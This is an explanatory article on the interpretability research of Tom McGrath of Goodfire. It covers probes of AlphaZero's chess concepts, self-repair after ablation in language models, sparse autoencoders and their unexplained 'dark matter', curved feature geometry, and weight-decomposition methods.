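# Tom McGrath on what interpretability can do for AI safety

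## Who Tom McGrath is and why he thinks neural networks can be understood

Tom McGrath is an AI researcher and the chief scientist of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inside of neural networks. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what each part of a network computes. Other kinds of interpretability measure how a network's output depends on its input, or build a simpler model that behaves similarly. The field bears on AI safety because developers train neural networks instead of programming them, so there are no written rules that someone could read to check how a language model answers a question. McGrath thinks researchers can recover much of what a network has learned, though today's tools fall well short. He also thinks better tools would let developers influence what a model learns in the first place.

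McGrath did a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics, and moved into AI after deciding around 2016 that it might become important. He worked at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023 and joined its safety team. *Thomas McGrath*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the chess program AlphaZero and the Hydra effect among his subjects at DeepMind. In the Hydra effect, later layers of a network make up for a part that a researcher has disabled. In August 2024 he explained his move into business on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. He had left DeepMind excited about interpretability but unsure what it was good for, which he saw as the great open question. He thought starting a company was the best test, because practical use exposes methods that make for a good paper but do not work very well.

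McGrath founded Goodfire with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, in June 2024 according to Contrary Research. The company had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview with McGrath and Balsam. McGrath therefore has a financial stake in whether interpretability succeeds, and he said in the interview that Goodfire has a lot riding on this.

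### What happens inside a language model

Suppose a user types "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the model continues with "basketball". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, i.e. a long list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there, so that for the vector x at one position a layer does roughly this:

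x → x + attention(x and earlier positions), then x → x + MLP(x)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it produces at any internal point for a particular input. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

McGrath used the Jordan example in the 2024 interview to explain how a model might recall a fact. "Michael" and "Jordan" mean little separately, so the first couple of layers combine them into something that stands for the man. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add facts about him to the residual stream. They have to add any fact that might be useful, because attention can't use later words, so nothing computed at "Jordan" can depend on "plays the sport of". At the end of the phrase, attention retrieves the fact about sport from the "Jordan" position, and the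 last layers choose between candidate words.

McGrath described much of this as intuition and the whole as an "incredibly low resolution sketch", but it has experimental support. With the logit lens, researchers stop the model at an intermediate layer and convert the vector there into a prediction. Predictions from early layers are nonsense, and those from later layers gradually converge on the right word. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt the whole computation and then restore one component at a time to see which one brings back the correct answer. For factual questions, it is often an MLP about a third of the way through the model.

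The fact "plays basketball" is an example of a feature, a property that a model represents internally. Researchers often treat features as directions in the space of activations, so the vector at "Jordan" is roughly a sum of directions, including one for basketball. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model needs to represent far more features than that. But the same space holds an enormous number of directions that are *almost* at right angles, and their slight overlaps rarely matter because any one passage of text involves only a few features. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

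One symptom of it is that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. McGrath's example is a neuron in an image model that fires for both car wheels and cat ears. He finds such neurons encouraging because firing for three or four things, rather than for everything, suggests a code that somebody could work out.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation, such as the path from "Jordan" through the MLPs to the attention step that fetches "basketball". A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build a probe for whether someone is an athlete, a researcher would record the activations for many names, label each name, and train the classifier to predict the labels. If it succeeds on names outside the training set, the activations carry that information in a form a small classifier can read.

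### The argument from structure in data

McGrath recalled in 2024 that interpretability was unfashionable for years, partly because many people believed there was nothing meaningful to find inside a network. His counterargument is essentially statistical. Training turns a network into a model of its data, and the data has structure because the world that produced it does. A network that models the data well enough must represent that structure internally, and different networks that learn from the same data should end up with somewhat similar representations. He illustrates this with chess, where anything that can't recognize a pin (a position in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it) will play badly.

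A network could in principle do well by memorising its data, but large language models tend to learn structure they can reuse on new text, because developers generally show them each piece of text only once and the task strains their capacity. They still memorise a great many facts, and McGrath said that nobody could yet explain how.

The argument gives a reason to expect structure in a network, but it doesn't show that people could recognise that structure. A network might capture the regularities of chess in terms that match nothing in any chess book. Language models are a poor test because they could pick up human concepts simply by learning from human writing. A better test is a system that became very good at something without human examples.

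### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues chose to study it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) because its training included no human games. AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A separate search procedure uses both to look ahead. The team studied only the network, which has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

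They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with explicit formulas for such things as king safety and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves. For every concept, every layer and many stages of training, they then fitted a probe of the form

g(z) = w · z + b

where z is the vector of activations, w a set of weights and b a constant. For yes-or-no concepts they passed the result through a function that turns it into a probability. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. The simplicity was deliberate, because a powerful probe could work out the concept by itself and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero. The team trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on about 30,000 others. For graded concepts the score was r², which is 1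 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

They also ran the probes on the raw board and on the untrained network for comparison. The board already contains all the information about a position, so a network can only rearrange that information so that a simple weighted sum can pick it out. A rise in the score over the raw board measures that rearrangement.

Many concepts did become readable in this sense, often with a steep rise around step 32,000 of a million training steps. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers from step 64,000 onwards. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move improved from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself looks ahead a little.

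The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from human concepts. When they used only piece counts, the value they inferred for each piece settled near the conventional one after 128,000 training steps. Material (who has more pieces, and better ones) mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility mattered more later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, reported a similar order in games between early versions of the program before he had seen the other results.

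The probes could barely read some concepts, however, and a disproportionate number of these were about pawns. Other concepts, including Stockfish's score for threats, were readable in early layers but became harder to read in later ones. The team also split the activations into components without using human labels. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that most of the components in later layers remained unexplained.

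Even a successful probe shows only a correlation. A probe for "can capture the opponent's queen" may have found something that accompanies that situation. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the information when it picks a move. Researchers would usually test this by changing one thing and observing the effect, but chess concepts depend on one another. If a queen shields its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers could alter the activations directly, but that might put the network into a state that no real position would produce. These probes also find only what somebody thought to look for.

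The study is still good evidence for McGrath's view, because recognisable human concepts emerged in a system that had no human examples to copy, as one would expect from his argument. But the study includes no estimate of how much of the network consists of such concepts, and a sceptic could point to the later layers, which remain unexplained.

### His replies to the sceptics

In the 2024 interview McGrath discussed the view that some features are intelligible but others will defeat all attempts at interpretation. He thought this position had been in retreat for some time. Sceptics had first expected researchers to find no interpretable concepts, then played down the ones they found, and now pointed to increasingly subtle ones. He said a real counterexample would be a feature that clearly matters, since the model breaks without it, but that still makes no sense after researchers have tried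 everything they can imagine. He did not know whether anyone had ever found one. In his experience people who give up on a feature have usually not looked for long, and those who trace where it comes from and what it affects tend to make progress. He also pointed out that humanity has understood relativity and built rockets.

The remark about rockets is an analogy and proves little. The rest of his argument appeals to the field's track record. That is evidence, but it comes from the easier cases, as he admitted when he said that researchers were picking the low-hanging fruit. He later co-authored a study of harder cases, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched AlphaZero for concepts that human games lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters solved a set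 of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. All four improved: from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

Schut and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept because the sample was tiny, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the exercise may simply have primed the players to look for stranger moves. The team had also kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The result therefore shows that people can learn *some* unfamiliar machine concepts, but provides little evidence about the rest. Players may also find the right move without being able to explain it, and the researchers warned that their own descriptions of the concepts might be incomplete.

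McGrath conceded one version of the doubt, that some features may never be worth the effort of understanding. In 2024 he called this partly a question of scale. By May 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, he was saying that the field could not productively spend a million dollars on a single training run for an interpretability tool because its methods were not good enough, which suggests that more money alone would not settle the matter. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has since mid-2024 become more pessimistic about the ambitious form of the project and more optimistic about pragmatic uses.

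Other sceptics accept that interpretability may work but doubt that anyone will need it, because they think some other method, such as further training, will do any given task better. McGrath found this unlikely on its face. He said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique of adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers, was very good in some ways but brittle as a means of control. He borrowed a friend's comparison with wheat, which farmers once improved by trial and error, keeping the plants they liked, and which genetic engineers can now change directly.

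This reply relies much more on analogy than the other one. The brittleness of current methods shows that there is room for something better, but McGrath offered no case in which interpretability had beaten them. Genetic engineering became possible once biologists knew a good deal about what genes do, and comparable knowledge of neural networks is what is in dispute. McGrath used the comparison again in February 2026, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, where it is still a forecast. In 2024 he acknowledged his own leanings, saying that if he believed these doubts too much he would be doing something else.

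Whether another method does better will depend on the task, and in the March 2026 interview McGrath named three tasks for interpretability. The first is scientific discovery. A model that predicts the weather or the shape of a protein better than any existing theory presumably contains knowledge that people could extract. The second is monitoring and auditing, in which people inspect a model's internals for problems that its answers may not reveal. The third is steering training, or "intentional design", in which developers would see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose what it keeps.

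## Self-repair: why removing a part of a model can mislead

Auditing a model's internals requires knowing which parts produce a given answer. The obvious test is ablation, which means disabling one part and seeing what changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a part of a language model can matter even when the answer survives without it, because later layers often make up for much of the loss. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but it is more commonly called self-repair.

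### Two measures of a layer's importance

The team studied a DeepMind language model of the Chinchilla family, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and looked at the token the model ranked first. A model gives each token a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The team subtracted the average score over all tokens from each score, so a positive number means that a token scored above average. They treated the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately, as an "attention layer" and an "MLP layer".

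A layer's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the top token's score. Nobody has to disable anything to measure it. Because the residual stream is a running total, the score is a sum as well:

score = (output 1 + output 2 + output 3 + …) · w / s

Here w is a fixed list of weights for the token in question, and s is a scale factor that keeps the final vector at a standard size. When s is held at its normal value, the direct effect of one layer is its own term, (output · w) / s.

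The *total effect* is how far the score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. The team ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. They used 15 replacements each time because the results varied a lot between them.

For most prompts and most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own term from the sum and may also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures also correlated poorly, except in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond to the ablation.

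### Where the missing effect goes

To locate the difference, the team recorded every layer's direct effect in a normal run, ablated one layer, and recorded them all again. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. This is the Hydra effect in the narrow sense, in which a later layer does more because an earlier one is missing.

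Late MLP layers were the other source of compensation. In a normal run, many of them lower the score of the token that the model is about to output, which the team called erasure. If an ablation removes an attention layer that promotes this token, the MLPs lower its score by less. This compensates for the missing layer without another layer taking over its work.

An invented example shows how the two add up. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of "baseball", and a researcher ablates it:

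| Part of the model | Adds before ablation | Adds after ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Late MLP layers | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

When this layer is removed, later layers compensate by adding 1.4, so the score falls by only 0.6. A ranking by ablation would put this layer below one that adds 1.0 and triggers no compensation, even though this layer adds 2.0 in the intact model.

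The team then ablated every layer in turn on all 1,209 prompts. Compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at attention layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how large. When the team ablated middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Early layers behaved differently because they add almost nothing to the score directly, but later layers depend on them heavily.

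The mix of the two sources also changed with depth. Other attention layers accounted for much more of the response to early ablations than at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLPs that suppressed the token less. The paper's most regular result therefore depends little on other attention heads compensating for the ablated layer.

### What it means for finding circuits

McGrath and his co-authors came across self-repair while trying to automate ablation, so that a program could find circuits by removing components and measuring the damage. Self-repair undermines this search because ranking components by total effect partly reflects how the damaged network behaves. The team took some comfort in finding that compensation was usually incomplete, which leaves some effect for the program to detect.

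Self-repair also makes it harder to say which component is responsible for an answer. One could count only the layer that produced the answer in the intact model, or also count the layers that would have produced much the same answer if that layer were removed. McGrath and colleagues did not settle the question, but suggested that formal theories of actual causation might help.

Measuring a layer's direct effect can also mislead. If a later MLP reliably undoes part of what the layer writes, the direct effect overstates the layer's influence. And an MLP that responds to the model's partly computed answer may not correspond to anything in the input text, so a researcher looking for the words or topics that activate it might find none.

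The team could not explain why a model would have this ability, since nobody disables its layers in normal use. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind had trained its model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and his co-authors suggested, as a conjecture, that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that tolerate failures.

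Their evidence came from one model and one kind of task, and they ablated whole layers, which they acknowledged was probably too coarse. They also measured compensation only by the top token's score. A later layer might restore that score without replacing the other information the ablated layer would have supplied.

### What later studies found

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, avoided the first two limits and much of the third. They ablated single attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They found self-repair again, especially in later layers, but it was partial and very noisy. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

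Some self-repair is a side effect of how a model scales its final vector. The model divides this vector by a scale factor s, which is proportional to the vector's length. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten the vector, and dividing by a smaller s enlarges the remaining components' contributions. If those contributions add up to 15 and s falls by 2%, the score rises by about 0.3 even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, though they gave the number only as a rough guide.

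They also traced erasure to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, for instance, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of a missing head's direct effect. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher could not list them once and correct for them.

They thought self-repair was less of a problem for circuit-finding than one might expect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and circuit-finding only requires deciding which ones belong in the circuit, so it can tolerate large underestimates of their importance. The errors should fall mainly on borderline components. On some narrow tasks, however, repair may be complete, and then the search could miss even an important component.

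Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was, in effect, purposeful, but later suspected that much of it was a by-product of something else. Two studies from 2026 support that suspicion. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied intact models. They compared the outputs of neighbouring layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families the average was around −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled the one before it. This cancellation developed during training and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network.

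The researchers then changed the strength of one layer's output. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer often began to write in the same direction as the removed output, which looks a lot like self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues cautioned that such a drastic change might trigger an unrelated mechanism. Neighbouring layers can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern of cancellation.

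Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the by-product idea more directly. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal they turned it down in steps. They called its strength λ, which is 1 normally, 0 at a neutral midpoint, and −1 when the neurons take the value they would have for the opposite statement. Then they measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict, and fitted

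contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution at the neutral midpoint and γ is a constant slope. A backup that waits for a failure should stay level and then jump. The contributions instead changed roughly in a straight line, and 68 of the 81 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of those the slope was negative. Such a component pulls against the main signal even in the intact model, pulls less as the signal weakens, and may end up helping. In Gemma, one went from −2.1 to +3.9.

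On this account, a full ablation shows only one point on a line, so a component that routinely offsets part of the signal looks as if it is responding to damage. This fits the Hydra paper's MLP results very well. It could also explain the attention results, since a component with a negative slope can add more as the signal weakens, but Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one true-or-false task, read the answer at a single token, and picked components whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in their experiment. This doesn't refute the earlier 30% figure, because they replaced one natural value with another, which need not shorten the final vector.

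Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes models for tabular data that recover after researchers skip a layer, although one of them typically did not recover from damage to its early layers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) studies an image model and uses as a control a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to what the removed block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

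### Whether the finding changed McGrath's outlook

The Hydra paper warns that measuring the damage from an ablation is not enough to judge a component's importance, and that the more important components may be the ones whose removal the model best withstands. A year later, in an August 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath described the past decade of interpretability as a story of "courage paying off".

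The paper's doubts about ablation are compatible with McGrath's optimism, which was about whether researchers can eventually make sense of what they find. His test for a truly uninterpretable feature relied on ablation, but self-repair mostly weakens the opposite inference, that a feature is unimportant because the model still performs well without it. The test would still miss any feature that later layers compensate for.

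His advice to trace the causes and effects of a difficult feature fits less well with his own Hydra paper, which showed how ablation, one of the main tools for such tracing, can mislead. The paper could also be read as an example of persistence, since the team began with two measures that disagreed and found two mechanisms that explained much of the disagreement. But researchers were still arguing about the underlying cause three years later.

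McGrath did not mention self-repair when the host asked what a sceptic would say in 2024, and his February 2026 essay for Goodfire doesn't mention it either. The essay does say that models learn to get around some attempts to block what training teaches them, but that involves changes to the weights, whereas self-repair occurs within a single run of a finished model.

McGrath left DeepMind in late 2023, the year the paper came out, but the timing doesn't show that the two were connected. By his own account, he was still excited about interpretability but unsure what he wanted to do with it. His MATS biography also lists work at DeepMind on copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the probability of a token the model is already predicting, so he evidently thought this kind of behaviour could be understood. He attributed the field's excitement in 2024 to the arrival of sparse autoencoders,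 which split a model's activations into much smaller pieces than the whole layers he had been ablating.

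## Sparse autoencoders, their limits and the alternatives

In August 2024, McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the main breakthrough of the past year and a half was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Until then, researchers had mostly studied neurons and circuits one at a time. He compared these researchers to the first neuroscientists, who drew individual cells by hand. An SAE produces hundreds of thousands of candidate features. Less than a year later, he was spending much of his time on what SAEs miss.

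### How an SAE works

An SAE is a separate and very wide network, which researchers train on activations they have recorded from the model. Because of superposition, each activation vector mixes many features together. The SAE tries to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, as given in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it first encodes the vector x and then decodes it:

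f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is a list of numbers with one entry for each direction in the dictionary, and ReLU turns negative entries into zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions themselves. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a constant, b_dec, plus every direction multiplied by its entry in f. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

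The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could reconstruct x in countless ways, few of which a person could interpret.

Researchers then read the passages where a given entry is high and name the feature. They can also add its direction to the model's activations and see what changes. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

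McGrath called the SAE "a fancy MLP" and said it was remarkable that SAEs worked at all. They also gave researchers two numbers to compete on: how many entries are active on average, and how well the model performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Interpretability had previously been too qualitative for that kind of competition.

SAEs needed a lot of parameters. McGrath's example was an SAE with 3 billion parameters for a single location in Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters in total. Each direction needs 4,096 numbers to detect it and another 4,096 to write it back, so 3 billion parameters are enough for about 370,000 directions. Covering the whole model would take an SAE for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output in each of 32 layers, which makes 96 SAEs with 288 billion parameters in total. He saw no reason to stop at 3 billion parameters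 per SAE, and at 12 billion each SAE would be larger than the model.

Inserting an SAE also made the model worse. McGrath said that roughly 95 per cent of performance was recovered, depending on the details. The loss matters because developers spend heavily on small improvements in prediction. He loosely suggested that it could be the difference between a $10 million model and a $1 million one.

### Two gaps between a model and its description

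In his May 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath attributed the problems with SAEs to two gaps, one between the model and the SAE's approximation of it, and another between a feature and the label someone gives it.

Better machine learning had already narrowed the gap in approximation. The original penalty, for instance, makes features too weak, because the SAE can lower it by shrinking the entries of f. Newer designs keep a fixed number of the largest entries, or count the active entries instead of adding up their sizes. Others train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

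Some distortions were harder to foresee. McGrath described a feature for "starts with the letter A" that fires on every such word except "aardvark". The dictionary also has a feature for "aardvark", and training for sparsity favors using that one direction to represent both facts over activating two. Researchers noticed this effect, which they call feature absorption, only because they had trained probes for first letters and found that the SAE's features didn't match the probes' results.

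A language model usually labels each feature by reading passages where the feature fired and guessing what they have in common. McGrath thought this was "a little primitive". He would also turn the feature up and down, and look at what feeds into it and what it affects. Even then, a surprising result could mean either that the feature isn't a real unit of the model's computation or that it is real but has the wrong name. He expected this to become clearer once researchers could trace circuits, since a real unit should take part in other computations that make sense.

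### Dark matter

Better SAEs can close the approximation gap only to the extent that their error keeps shrinking as they grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran about 247,000 activations through existing SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the error, x − x̂, for each activation. They then fitted the best linear map from x to the error on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest.

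The errors were surprisingly predictable. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the errors. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

The team then split the error into the part that the map predicts and the remainder, which they called nonlinear error. The predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, so it probably includes ordinary features that a larger dictionary would pick up. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across SAEs with very different widths but about the same number of active entries. If this trend continues, the error will level off in larger SAEs, leaving part of the activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" for everything an SAE leaves out,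 while McGrath mostly means the part that more scale would not remove.

Several checks suggested that nonlinear error differs from the predictable part. A new SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Both differences are modest. A more thorough way of choosing the active entries cut the total error by 3 to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of nonlinear error. The plateau is less certain in other layers, where nonlinear error seemed to fall a little as the SAEs widened.

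McGrath took the result seriously but had doubts about what it showed. He knew of no one who had repeated the study, and newer kinds of SAE might do better, though he suspected they would also leave dark matter behind. The scaling curve measured how well SAEs reconstruct activations, so he also wondered whether the missing part was just noise that didn't affect the model's output.

Engels and colleagues had some evidence against the noise explanation. They ran Gemma 2 9B on SAE reconstructions from one layer and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the model uses the nonlinear part. The experiment doesn't show whether the curve would also flatten if they had measured predictions instead of activations, which is the analysis McGrath wanted to see.

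### Why more directions don't find a ring

Dark matter may come partly from structure that straight directions fit badly. McGrath gave the example of data that lies on a ring around the origin. Each point can be described by its angle alone, but an SAE could use any number of directions to represent the ring.

The arithmetic is simple if the ring has radius 1 and only one direction is active at a time. Take a point at an angle δ from the nearest direction. The SAE does best by scaling that direction to length cos δ, which leaves an error of sin δ. With n evenly spaced directions, the worst point lies halfway between two of them, where δ = π/n, so

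worst error = sin(π/n)

The error is about 0.43 with 7 directions and about 0.045 with 70. Making the dictionary ten times larger cuts the error to roughly a tenth, but someone reading the results would still see 70 separate features and no ring.

The sparsity penalty partly causes this. Four directions pointing up, down, left and right could rebuild every point on the circle exactly, but most points would need two of them at once, which the penalty discourages. Even with those four directions, somebody would still have to notice that the two numbers always trace a circle.

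Language models seem to represent the days of the week in a ring, but an SAE would typically return seven unrelated features, one for each day. This does little harm when there are only seven days. In March 2026, McGrath described a harder case on The Cognitive Revolution, in which a model represents numbers along a helix. An SAE feature for "about five" fires weakly at three, more strongly at four, most strongly at five, and then more weakly again past five. The feature covers only part of the helix, and McGrath wanted the whole curve, which researchers loosely call a manifold.

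His reason was that he wanted circuits to explain more than single examples. Anthropic had traced how its model Claude adds particular pairs of numbers, but each trace explains only one sum, and McGrath thought a circuit for addition should cover any two numbers. To describe such a circuit, researchers would first have to map the manifold, the shape formed by all the values the model can represent, and then follow how each layer bends it into a new shape. He also had a practical motive, since a developer who wants to change how a model handles dates doesn't want to correct each day of the week separately as it comes up in the data.

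Some of the apparent oddness of language models might come from the tools used to study them. Anthropic's traces make addition look like a patchwork of overlapping rules of thumb, but Balsam suggested in 2025 that the model might be doing something smoother that the tool can't show. He also said that most of what models compute may be messy heuristics. If so, a method that always finds elegant curves would also be misleading.

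Goodfire has since studied this at length in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), which covers circles for days of the week, a curved surface for colours, and the tree of life in a model trained on genomes. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026), by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues including McGrath, identifies three ways in which an SAE's straight directions can represent a curved shape, and uses this to build an automated method for finding such shapes. McGrath was more cautious in a February 2026 essay for Goodfire, writing that researchers could not yet characterise or exploit manifolds "without substantial effort".

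### Judging a decomposition by its length

If both 70 directions and one angle can describe a ring, researchers need a reason to prefer the angle. In 2025, McGrath proposed using minimum description length, the principle of choosing the description that takes the fewest bits to send when several are equally accurate. Researchers usually compare SAEs on two scales, sparsity and accuracy, and description length would replace them with one.

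The principle favors descriptions that use relationships between features, while an SAE's sparsity penalty is the same whether or not those relationships are used. Suppose a "dog" feature is active on 1 token in 100, and a "poodle" feature is active on 1 in 10 of those tokens and no others. Reporting an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If the description treats the two features as unrelated, reporting that both are active takes 6.6 + 10.0 = 16.6 bits. If it includes the fact that poodles are dogs, the same report takes 6.6 + 3.3, or about 10 bits.

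The ring is less straightforward. It takes about 6 bits to say which of 70 directions is active, and about the same to give the angle to that precision. Using a circle saves bits only if one also counts the description of the dictionary, because 70 directions take far more space to describe than one circle. McGrath acknowledged that description length is hard to calculate. He called it in some sense the ideal target for training, but nobody could yet optimise it directly.

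### Decomposing the weights

SAEs decompose a model's activations, while another line of work decomposes its weights. McGrath regards the two as complementary. He thinks of a network as a huge causal graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as the edges between them. The aim of interpretability is to replace this graph with a smaller one that people can follow. He compares choosing between activations and weights to choosing between nodes and edges, and thinks a graph needs both.

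The most developed version comes from his own company. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points along v and writes that amount in the direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

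A second network estimates the importance g of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance g should be able to run at any strength between g and 1 without much effect on the model's output. Training pushes the scores down, so that few pieces count as necessary, and penalises any change in the output when the other pieces are weakened or removed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most. This search is the "adversarial" part and the main advance on an earlier method, stochastic parameter decomposition, which researchers had applied only to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

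Because the requirement covers *any* combination of removals, VPD counts two pieces as important even if they cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, which makes them look irrelevant, but removing either one alone changes it. Counting both seems wise because the work on self-repair found that layers often offset one another.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of 38,912 possible pieces, and a typical token needed 205 of them. Many respond to recognisable things. For example, two pieces in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Attention had been hard to analyse with earlier methods because a single computation can be spread over several heads. As a proof of concept, the team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts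 emotions.

The decomposed model predicts text less well than the original, and how much less depends on which pieces stay in. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better), and how much of the original model's training compute it took to predict equally well:

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
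| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Twelve per cent is better than it sounds, since an earlier test that replaced just one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million directions scored 10%. The comparison is rough because the models are so different, but it supports McGrath's remark about how much small losses in prediction matter.

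VPD also compared well with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD gave better predictions with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the team matched the objectives, although VPD performed better on objectives it had not been trained on. VPD was also less prone to splitting one feature into many finer ones, which is another form of the ring problem.

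The method did badly in the worst-case test, which searched for a harmful combination of the pieces it scores as unimportant. On a scale where 0 means identical, the output had drifted from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but these pieces can evidently still severely disrupt the model when combined.

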